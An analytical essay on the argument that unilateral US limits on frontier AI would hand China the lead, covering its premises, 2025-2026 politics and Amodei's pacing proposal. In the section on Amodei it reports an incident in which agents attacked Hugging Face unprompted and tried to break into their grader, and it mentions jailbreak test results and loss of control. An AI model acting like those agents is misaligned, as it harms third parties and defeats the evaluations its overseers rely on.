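# The "China won't impose these controls" argument against unilateral AI restrictions

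## What the argument claims

Opponents of legal limits on advanced artificial intelligence often object that China would not adopt the same limits. They argue that a country that restricted its own developers would lose ground to China, and that the dangerous technology would arrive anyway, from a less welcome source. The objection applies to any *unilateral restriction*, a limit on AI development that one country or bloc adopts without waiting for its rivals to do the same. People raise it mostly about the United States, whose companies build most of the strongest systems, and sometimes about the European Union.

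President Donald Trump gave a version of this argument on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on 8 November 2026, days after his party lost both the House and the Senate in midterm elections (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). He told his interviewer, the columnist Ross Douthat, that the risks of AI were manageable and that he would work with Democrats on safeguards. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, but he objected to rules that would leave America far behind China, where he claimed there were no guardrails at all. The Indian newspaper Financial Express quotes his reason: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) adds that the level of safeguards he would accept remains unclear.

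This was milder than his line in September, when he told an industry audience by telephone that the fear of an AI takeover was a "hoax" and, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". The French writer Lautier was unimpressed by the change. Trump's order of December 2025 had directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws such as California's in court, and had asked his adviser David Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them. Lautier therefore remarks in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that the guardrails Trump accepts are the ones that have not yet been written. Trump's condition about China was the same in both months. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story of 13 September carried by ABC7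 Los Angeles, reports that he granted that some regulation was necessary but worried about the American edge.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) called the underlying fear a rare belief that Trump shared with his predecessor, Joe Biden. The article described the choice as keeping the American advantage in AI or risking a world dominated by communist China.

### Who builds frontier AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. In the United States, five private companies do nearly all of this work: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), a transcript of Trump's remarks to reporters after a September luncheon on AI, lists speakers from all five. It also lists Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which designs the chips that much of the industry uses to train its models.

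The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. They are also companies rather than government laboratories, though their government has much more power over business than the American government does. Several of them publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. American *export controls* limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, which has pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic chips from firms such as Huawei.

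Most people who make the argument treat the contest as one between the United States and China. Trump told Douthat that nobody else was in it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, draws quite different conclusions but also described the two on PBS as the countries with the most capability. The United States is for now the *leader* and China the *follower*. The *lead* is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Trump puts it at about a year, according to Arab48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026), but other estimates differ.

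### The four premises

Speakers usually compress the argument into a sentence or two. A column in a conservative American outlet, Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026), warns that an American slowdown, or guardrails, "won't stop bad actors in China or elsewhere from pushing forward", and that these actors would celebrate as the United States fell behind. Written out in full, the reasoning takes four steps:

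1. The restriction would slow the restricted side materially.
2. The rival would not match it.
3. The rival would therefore gain a lead or close the gap.
4. That outcome is worse than the harm the restriction would prevent.

The argument needs all four. A critic has to defeat only one, and different critics choose different ones.

Premise 1 is about the burden of the controls, and it includes the word "materially" because every rule takes some time to follow. A rule that delayed a company with a year's lead by one week would satisfy the premise only technically.

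Premise 2 is a prediction about what China would do once the United States had acted. *Matching* means that the rival adopts a comparable restriction, either by agreement or on its own. Trump's remark that China has no guardrails is a claim about the present. It would be some evidence for the prediction if it were true, but a government with no rules today might adopt some later in return for American ones. China does have binding rules for some AI services, though it might still refuse the particular limit in question. Douthat replied that China has the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump agreed that whatever President Xi Jinping says there is law. This does little to support either side, because a leader with such powers could match an American restriction quickly, without a legislature, and drop it just as quickly.

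Premise 3 follows from the first two only if China's speed does not depend on that of the United States. Part of China's progress may come from imitation, for instance through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities cheaply. To the extent that China advances in this way, slowing the United States would also slow China, and the gap would shrink by less than it would if the two speeds were independent.

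Premise 4 moves from engineering and diplomacy to a comparison of two bad outcomes. The first is the harm a country suffers when its rival gets the technology first, and the second is the harm the restriction was meant to prevent. One can accept the premise because one thinks the first outcome terrible or the second unlikely, and Trump has given both reasons. He told CBS that the winner would acquire enormous power and that an America that had lost its advantage would be in a very weak position. He told Douthat that the danger was less real than people say. In September he added that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. If he is right about that, a lead offers some protection as well as power.

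### Which restrictions are at issue

"Regulation" and "guardrails" cover measures that differ greatly in what they require of developers. The mildest are transparency duties, which require a company to publish how it assesses the dangers of its models or report serious incidents to a public body. Testing duties go further and require the company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, sometimes with outside evaluators. A licensing regime requires the company to get official permission to train or release a model above some level of capability. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing capability progress without halting it. A *pause* is a halt to the training of more capable models, for a set time or until a condition is met.

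All of these have had advocates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to pace itself, and in a passage that Krugman (2026), in *The MAGA Plot(s) to Destroy Humanity*, quotes, he says that the most effective method would be regulation of every American frontier company, since that would bind the unwilling as well. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants more than that. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports her appeal to Congress to pause advanced AI development and to ban *superintelligence*, by which she means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. (Trump uses the same word for AI of any kind.)

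The argument applies to these measures unequally because of premise 1. Pauses and pacing slow development by definition, which is why their supporters want them. If the follower keeps up its speed, a six-month pause shortens the lead by six months, and six months of work at half speed shortens it by three. On Trump's figure of one year, a six-month pause that China ignored would leave the United States with half its lead, while an eighteen-month pause would put China half a year ahead. Whether the rival narrows the gap or passes the leader therefore depends as much on the length of the restriction as on its kind.

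Anyone who applies the argument to the milder measures has to show that they cause a delay at all. Staff can write a transparency report while their colleagues train the next model. A test before release postpones the sale of a finished model, but may or may not hold up research on its successor. The effect of licensing is hard to predict because it depends on how fast the licensing body decides and how often it refuses. The Townhall sentence makes the same argument against a "slowdown" and "regulatory guardrails", but premise 1 needs a separate defence for the guardrails that it does not need for the slowdown.

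Two other measures, the European Union's AI Act and American export controls, fit the argument awkwardly. The AI Act already places obligations on the makers of large models, and Lautier complains that European firms are caught between Brussels's rules and Washington's opposite approach. But the Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. Chinese developers that want European customers must also comply, so the Act is partly a condition of sale and only partly a limit on Europe's own developers. Export controls restrict what American firms may sell, not what they may build, and are meant to slow the follower. Townhall cites them as a control that backfired because China responded by developing its own capabilities and selling them around the world. Even if that account is fair, it describes a rival's response to pressure rather than the response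 to restraint that premise 2 concerns.

### Two conclusions from the same premises

People who accept all four premises can still disagree about what to do. Some oppose any restrictions. Others would seek a limit that binds both countries and adopt none until the other side does.

Strictly, the premises support only the second conclusion, because they describe what happens when one side restrains itself and the other carries on. If China matched the restriction, premise 2 would be false, premise 3 would lose its support, and the argument would give no reason to oppose the measure. Concluding "do not restrict" as a general policy requires another premise, such as that China would refuse every acceptable agreement, or that it would sign one and cheat. These claims may be correct, but they need their own evidence. China's unwillingness to follow an American example without getting anything in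 return is weak evidence about what it would accept in a bargain.

*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, presents the confusion as a comic dialogue. A supporter proposes negotiating a mutual pause that each side could verify, and the opponent objects that a unilateral pause would hand the future to China. The supporter explains again, then asks whether the real worry is that China would not agree, that it would not keep its word, or that a pause would throw away the benefits of AI. The opponent answers each question by repeating that America cannot pause alone. The dialogue is invented, and Alexander has a side in the dispute, so it does not show how common the mistake is, but the post also collects statements from the people the opponent thinks he is answering. The campaign group PauseAI says that it is "primarily" asking for an international pause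 under a treaty that includes China. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that he wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to stop that none of them suffers by it, not for his own country to stop and fall behind. The computer scientist David Krueger describes a sequence in which company leaders first agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and then other countries. Anyone who makes such a conditional promise gives up nothing until the others join, so premise 1 does not apply to it.

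Sullivan holds the same conclusion much more cautiously. He argued on PBS that the United States and China should build on their earlier understanding about AI and nuclear weapons, which was modest and took nearly a year to negotiate but showed that such agreements are possible.

The post's claim that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause is somewhat overstated. Ansari's appeal, as reported by Common Dreams, asks Congress to act urgently and sets no condition about China. Amodei's regulation would bind American companies, and by itself is also a unilateral restriction. Advocates of a joint limit often support a domestic law as the first step towards it, and an opponent who hears only about that step can reasonably reply that it is unilateral. Both sides therefore shift between the two conclusions. Opponents answer a proposal for joint restraint as if it were a proposal to stop alone, while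 supporters defend a domestic measure by pointing to a treaty that does not exist yet.

### Who bears the harm

How much a country gains from restricting AI on its own depends on where the harm falls. Some harms are *local*, meaning they stay mostly within the country that takes the risk. If a government lets companies use unreliable AI to decide who gets a loan or a hospital bed, the errors hurt its own citizens. A country can end such a harm through its own laws whatever China does, and if China is careless about the same risk, the harm falls mostly on people in China.

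Other harms are *shared*. The clearest example is *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against human interests and nobody can correct them. The effects would not stop at the border of the country whose laboratory caused it. Common Dreams reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that humanity might lose control of a system that improves itself, and that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Many people reject such estimates. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of the idea of machines with motives of their own, but accepts that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with the same tools. Such misuse can be local, as fraud against pensioners usually is, or shared, as a man-made epidemic certainly would be.

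An example with invented numbers shows how this difference affects the argument. Suppose that development in each country carries an independent 5 per cent chance of disaster. If each disaster would affect only the country that caused it, a country that stops cuts its own risk from 5 per cent to zero. If either disaster would strike both countries, each faces a 9.75 per cent risk while both continue, and a country that stops alone cuts its risk to the 5 per cent that comes from its rival. That reduction is nearly as large as in the local case, but the country cannot reach zero by itself. Its decision also lowers the rival's risk to 5 per cent, though the rival has given up nothing.

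If the danger instead comes only from building a particular system for the first time, and someone is bound to build it, then a country that stops alone changes only who builds it. The risk stays at 5 per cent unless one builder is more careful than the other. This is roughly the reasoning behind Trump's reply when Douthat asked whether competition with China justified the risk. Trump said Beijing would go on developing the technology anyway.

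A shared danger also weakens the argument in two ways. It gives the rival its own reason to hold back, which makes premise 2 less secure than it would be for a local harm. It also makes winning less valuable, since a country can come first in the race and then suffer a disaster caused by its own system. Defeat by a rival, by contrast, harms only the loser. Someone who fears Chinese power and thinks loss of control is a fantasy will find premise 4 nearly obvious, while someone who fears loss of control but not Chinese power may accept the first three premises and still reject the fourth.

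## The case against slowing down alone

The most serious opponents of slowing down alone argue roughly as follows. If a technology will give the first country to build it a military advantage that no other country can overcome, and the likely runner-up is a one-party state that jails its critics and is only a year or two behind, then a democracy that halts its own work for the sake of safety may lose the means to defend itself. It also doesn't get the safety, because a less careful government builds the same technology a little later. Most of the politicians and lobbyists who have used this argument gave only part of it, and they used it against restrictions that had little in common.

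### From facial recognition to the state AI laws

American worries about a Chinese lead date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that limiting American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors under different rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of such appeals, treats his testimony as an early attempt to prevent regulation. Zuckerberg relied mostly on premise 2, that China would not match the restriction.

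In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, count more than 30,000 signatures. *Stop the AI Pause*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, accepts that AI carries risks but maintains that even a temporary limit creates more strategic problems than it solves for democracies with an authoritarian rival. Its example is the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and kept developing them. This is a more pessimistic version of premise 2, in which the rival promises to match the restrictions and then cheats. AEI directs the example at advocates of "a unilateral halt", but it counts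 at least as much against a treaty. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, complains that opponents have used the open letter for years to mock anyone who warns about AI, including people who never wanted a pause.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued more broadly in his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, against almost any limit that he thought came from panic. He wrote that AI has no goals and is no more likely than a toaster to decide to kill its owner. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2023) summary, he called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". His argument relies almost entirely on premise 4, which is easy for him to defend because he has already put the harm that restrictions would prevent close to zero. Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, does not believe that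 AI will kill everyone either, but he objects that Andreessen compared the worriers to an apocalypse cult instead of answering them. The objection matters because the comparison in premise 4 is only as reliable as the estimate of the harm that the restriction would prevent.

The following year Andreessen's firm paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to share safety test results with the federal government. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said the order had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Both restrictions were mild, so premise 1 needed a defence, but neither the slogan nor Sacks' remark included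 an estimate of the delay.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest version of the argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted the United States to keep a wide lead, build its computing centres at home and protect its laboratories from Chinese spies, and he thought it "fanciful" to rely on a safety treaty instead. He was not arguing against a particular bill. The chapter relies on premise 4 and, unlike most statements of the argument, also gives reasons why he thinks an agreement with China would fail.

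The fight over state laws in 2025 had much less to do with superintelligence. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into a budget bill. *A Dangerous Plan to 'Win' the AI Race is Circulating*, in The Washington Post, criticised the ban as extraordinarily broad. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that opposed the ban, counts over a hundred state laws on AI since 2019, many of them on matters such as fake videos of election candidates. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In November Trump asked Congress to put a ban in the annual defence bill instead. He promised that with such a ban "nobody will ever be able to compete with America", according to a news report reposted by the blog intuitivefred888 (2025). Congress left it out, and Trump then issued his December executive order against the state laws.

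This whole campaign relied on Premise 1. The head of the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American companies and let China pull ahead. Fifty sets of rules probably cost more to follow than one. But that is an objection to inconsistency, which a strict federal law would also fix. And a ban on fake election videos does not delay the training of a frontier model.

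In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Although the statement did not single out the United States, James Pethokoukis of AEI replied that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as quoted by Roussel and colleagues, and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's superintelligence plans. His argument depended mainly on premises 2 and 3. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, also opposed a ban. Its *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) instead recommends auditing high-risk systems and monitoring incidents, so ITIF does not oppose all restrictions.

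When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban in 2026, ITIF (2026) answered that China would not stop "simply because the United States does" and that the ban would do nothing to remove the underlying risks. The second claim holds only if the danger comes from the first superintelligence, whoever builds it, rather than from each country's programme separately.

### September 2026

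By September 2026 senior members of the government were making the argument, and several heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages American relations with China on AI, had called China's getting ahead the "biggest risk", according to *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). On 8 September he told a Breitbart event that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also reports that Trump had aimed similar warnings at people who wanted to limit the building of data centres. Communities usually oppose data centres because of electricity prices, water and noise, and many have no view about superintelligence. But premise 1 is stronger for limits on data centres than for a transparency rule, because companies cannot train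 larger models without somewhere to put the chips.

Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September. The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He also wanted Congress to resist an "emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium because of China, but accepted independent auditors and transparency as possible guardrails (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). He rejected a transnational agency for AI but expected Trump and Xi to make commitments to one another. Johnson therefore applied the argument to a pause, where premise 1 is hard to deny, and not to the milder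 measures.

He also said that companies were free to slow down if they wished. This fits badly with his reason for opposing a moratorium, since a delay shrinks the lead by the same amount whether Congress or a company's board orders it. He might answer that a company can resume work within days if China gets close, while a law takes months to repeal.

Trump's contribution that week rested on premise 4 alone. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

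Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September that it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" had the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He opposed a slowdown that came with a liability waiver. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he called holding the laboratories responsible for what they build the best safeguard. (Amodei had asked for something narrower, a waiver for certain conversations between companies about safety.) Liability itself burdens American developers, and it produces safety partly by making them hold back a model they are unsure about. So Bessent was willing to accept some delay, provided that the companies, not the government, decided when.

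Bessent also gave critics of premise 3 some support when he said that Chinese developers distil American models, "which is a polite scientific word for steal". His own remedy was more American open-source AI to compete with the free Chinese models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

### A decisive advantage

Anyone who claims that winning is everything has to explain what the winner gets. Aschenbrenner gives the most detailed explanation. He writes that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

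Aschenbrenner illustrates the effect of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted a hundred hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It could even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors would find submarines, and swarms of tiny drones would disable missiles before launch. If AI improved itself fast enough, a lead of a few months might be decisive.

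The analogy leaves out the stage of turning designs into weapons. The coalition fought with equipment that its factories had already built and its soldiers had trained with for years. A country that is ahead in AI has better designs but must still build the weapons while a nuclear-armed rival watches. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown frictions could slow this down, but replies that AI would automate the factories too and that superhuman hacking needs no factories. This is a fair answer, but it makes the decisive advantage depend on several developments that nobody has yet observed, and on their arriving faster than the follower can react.

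Another objection is that China may not be trying to win this particular race. Andrew Lohn (2026), testifying to a commission that advises Congress on China, said that American companies were pursuing a self-improving AI that would bring "runaway advantages", whereas China appeared to be competing in a different race. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main plan for the technology, does not mention superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through ordinary industries. Aschenbrenner anticipated this objection in 2024. He writes that Google also looked far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. He argues that once Beijing understood what was at stake, it could build power stations faster than the United States and steal the algorithms. Because he is predicting that Beijing will change its mind, the plans it published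 beforehand cannot refute him, but they are evidence against the claim that both countries are already in the race.

Some officials in the Trump administration do not believe the AI race has a finish line. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that human-level AI is imminent a distraction and said events had proved it wrong. For Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American technology. A country can regain lost market share, so this kind of race is a much weaker reason to risk catastrophe. Most people who hold this view think that risk is small, so they can still reach the same conclusion as Aschenbrenner.

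### Repression and coercion

Andreessen thought the danger lay in how China would use AI. He wrote that its rulers saw the technology as a means of controlling their population and intended to spread it abroad. In the extracts in buchman.co.il's *Why AI Will Save the World*, he lists the channels as 5G networks, loans under China's Belt and Road programme, and apps such as TikTok.

Aschenbrenner argues that such control could be permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order or join a coup, but a ruler with robotic forces and AI that could detect disloyalty would not need anyone's cooperation. Aschenbrenner is unsure which values are right and wants to keep the institutions that let societies discover they were wrong, so he says his worry is not simply that Western values are better.

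An American lead would do little for people in China, whose government already censors and watches them with much weaker tools, so the reason to want one has to be preventing China from coercing other countries. But if whoever controls superintelligence can crush all opposition, an American president or the head of a company could do so too, and Aschenbrenner himself calls the temptation terrible. He answers that the American constitution offers some protection and one-party rule offers none. That is a reason to prefer an American winner, but it is weaker than it first appears, because elections and courts restrain a leader who needs other people's cooperation, and by his own account superintelligence removes that need.

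### Who writes the rules

People who make this argument often say that the country leading in AI will set the world's standards. Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". In Aschenbrenner's account of how this might work, the United States would first secure a lead that China could not close. It would then offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and not to interfere in China's affairs if China accepted limits on dangerous uses. His model is the nuclear order, in which Washington helped other countries with civilian nuclear power and they agreed not to build bombs.

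The history of that order is less encouraging than he suggests. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed to place atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. By the time the two countries negotiated the text of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty together, both had large arsenals. Aschenbrenner could reply that a few early atomic bombs did not give the complete dominance he expects from superintelligence, so Stalin had a choice that a defeated China would lack. But he also fears that a government about to lose might attack the other side's computing centres, so China might still have a choice before it was defeated.

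Aschenbrenner adds something the bare argument lacks, a reason to reject even a joint agreement on limits before anyone has won. The arms agreements of the 1980s were stable, he says, because each side kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI decided everything, an AI treaty would resemble disarmament to almost zero, where one secret crash programme would win the whole contest. Each side would fear that the other was cheating and would cheat first. This reasoning is sound if a short lead would be decisive, which is again the assumption in question. It also assumes that the winner would benefit from winning. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the institute behind the superintelligence statement, show with a formal model that restraint can be in a side's own interest once the expected harm from losing control is high enough.

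Rules also spread through products, and the most capable model is not always the most widely used. Kumari cites a Fortune figure that Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of downloads in the previous year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, more than the American share. Users choose them largely because they are cheap and adaptable. Bessent's call for American open models is a sensible response, but it has little to do with how fast the leading American laboratories should develop AI.

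### A lead that buys safety

Aschenbrenner, unlike Andreessen, takes loss of control seriously, and he uses it as a further reason for staying ahead. He expects that the United States may have to delay for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power to research on keeping AI systems under control. A six-month delay would leave the United States eighteen months ahead if it started with a two-year lead, but four months behind if its lead were only two months, and he doubts that any government would accept falling behind. In a close race, both governments would rush through the most dangerous period with no time to correct mistakes.

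This is probably the most persuasive of the supporting reasons, because it appeals to people who fear AI more than they fear China. But a lead protects people only if the country that holds it uses it to slow down. A government will be told not to slow down whether its lead is narrow, because the risk is too great, or wide, because it would throw away its advantage. Unless the speaker says how large a lead is enough, the argument postpones caution indefinitely. Aschenbrenner comes close when he calls a two-year lead "healthy", a standard that Trump's estimate of one year does not meet.

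The best reply is that a careful leader would save its lead for the end, because people should learn more from six months of safety research on a nearly superintelligent system than from six months on today's models. Amodei starts from the same reasoning in his plan to slow down within the lead, and disagrees mainly about whether that time has come. Waiting is wise only if people can recognise the critical moment when it arrives and still have the authority to stop.

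Talk of a race may also shrink the lead. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, whose first sentence is about a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that the sentence made it harder for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, and Chinese officials have their own reasons to compete, but it suggests that the United States has some influence over whether premise 2 holds.

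### The speakers' interests

Many of the argument's best-known users profit from the policies it supports. When Andreessen's essay appeared, Fortune (2023) pointed out that AI was central to many of the start-ups he invests in. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essays. Transformer reports that the fund manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. OpenAI mentioned China over 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan, including to argue for looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

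None of this shows that a premise is false, since Andreessen's investments don't determine whether China would match an American pause. But a speaker's interest does reduce the weight of claims that rest on their word. According to Transformer, Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Listeners had to trust Altman about a secret programme, whereas anyone can check Aschenbrenner's reasoning about treaties. Transformer also acknowledges that some people who make the argument believe it sincerely, and discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

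Supporters of slowing down have also been accused of self-interest. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent accused the laboratories of seeking an arrangement that was "good business for them, bad business for the American people". Bessent had told the House committee that large laboratories wanted to capture the regulators and keep out competitors. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who think that both American camps are protecting an American lead. One of them, Ma Jihua, says that the companies all want others to slow down while they keep running. If self-interest were enough to refute a position, these accusations would refute both the case for slowing down and the case against it.

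A better reason to be suspicious of the appeal to China is that people have used it to support opposite policies. Anthropic cites the danger of a Chinese lead when it asks for tighter export controls. Nvidia, which would like to sell more chips in China, calls those controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. At most one of them can be right about what helps the United States stay ahead, so invoking China is not enough to establish whether a given restriction would make the country lose its lead.

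## The case for slowing down within the lead

Some people who fear a Chinese lead want American companies to slow down anyway. They argue that a leader can give up part of its lead and should use the time to make AI safer, as long as it speeds up again before the follower overtakes it. Amodei made the best-known case for this in his September essay on pacing.

Amodei accepts more of the argument about China than most advocates of caution do, but he disagrees with premise 3, which covers both China closing some of the gap and China taking the lead. Only the second seems worse to him than the danger of going too fast.

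### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, and Amodei compares studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and two developments persuaded him that researchers need more time to do it. One is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. The other is a summer 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to and tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could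 take over the internet.

He wants companies to take long enough to make each model safe, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have done so.

The first of his three steps is therefore to put evaluators from outside groups, such as the testing organisation METR, inside each frontier company with roughly the access that employees have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. It takes little time and does not require a lead, but the other two steps depend on having these evaluators in place, because no company can rely on a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can check.

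In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. An agreement to hold back products may break competition law, so Amodei asks for an antitrust waiver. He also wants legislation, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws take time and that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime.

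The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Kumari places testing for acute risks, a global standards body and perhaps a speed limit on recursive self-improvement between these two. Amodei thinks a broad limit on progress would be very hard to agree because any party that cheated would gain so much. He would accept an agreement only if the parties could verify it thoroughly, or if it were so narrow that breaking it would not give either side an overwhelming military advantage.

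In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into principles for an American law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### How far he would slow

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that the September essay limits any slowdown by democracies to the lead American companies have over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slowed down more than that, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei agrees with Bessent that this would be gravely dangerous. He argues that the Chinese projects would run the same risks of losing control that American companies were trying to avoid, and that if they got through those risks, China could dominate democracies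 militarily, for example with drones.

Because the limit depends on the lead, Amodei also wants to make the lead larger. He asks the United States and its allies to restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to stop smuggling. He would bar Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely by renting time on them in foreign data centres. He wants American companies to protect their models' weights from theft, and the government to act against unauthorised distillation. Kumari reports that Amodei believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

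Anthropic had made most of these demands four months earlier in *2028* (2026), which did not propose a slowdown. The paper describes two possible futures. In one, Washington closes the loopholes in its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, it leaves them open and Chinese models trail by only a few months, close enough for China to catch up in military use and sales abroad. Anthropic put the lead in May 2026 at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain.

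The paper also warns, as Aschenbrenner does, that a close race makes safety harder, and adds that governments would hesitate to regulate. To show that Chinese developers are less careful, it cites a test by an American government body in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, against 8 per cent for American models. The test is good evidence about misuse but little evidence about whether DeepSeek could lose control of a more advanced system.

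In May, Anthropic wanted the United States to build up a lead, and by September its chief executive wanted the country to use its lead to slow down. These aims are compatible if the slowdown uses up only part of the lead. If it uses up all of it, the United States ends up in the close race that the May paper warned about.

### How much time a lead buys

A little arithmetic shows what Amodei's limit allows. The numbers are illustrative and are not his.

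A lead can be measured in months of work at full speed. If the leader starts L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of its old pace while the follower continues at full speed, then after t months the follower has done t months of work and the leader has done ft. The lead has shrunk to L − (1 − f)t, and it reaches zero when t = L/(1 − f). The leader is then (1 − f)t = L months behind where it would have been at full speed.

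If a leader with a six-month lead slows to half speed, the gap closes after twelve months, and the leader's progress has been delayed by six months. If it stops completely, the gap closes after six months, and the delay is also six months. Each month of delay uses up one month of lead, so the leader's pace affects only how long the slowdown can last.

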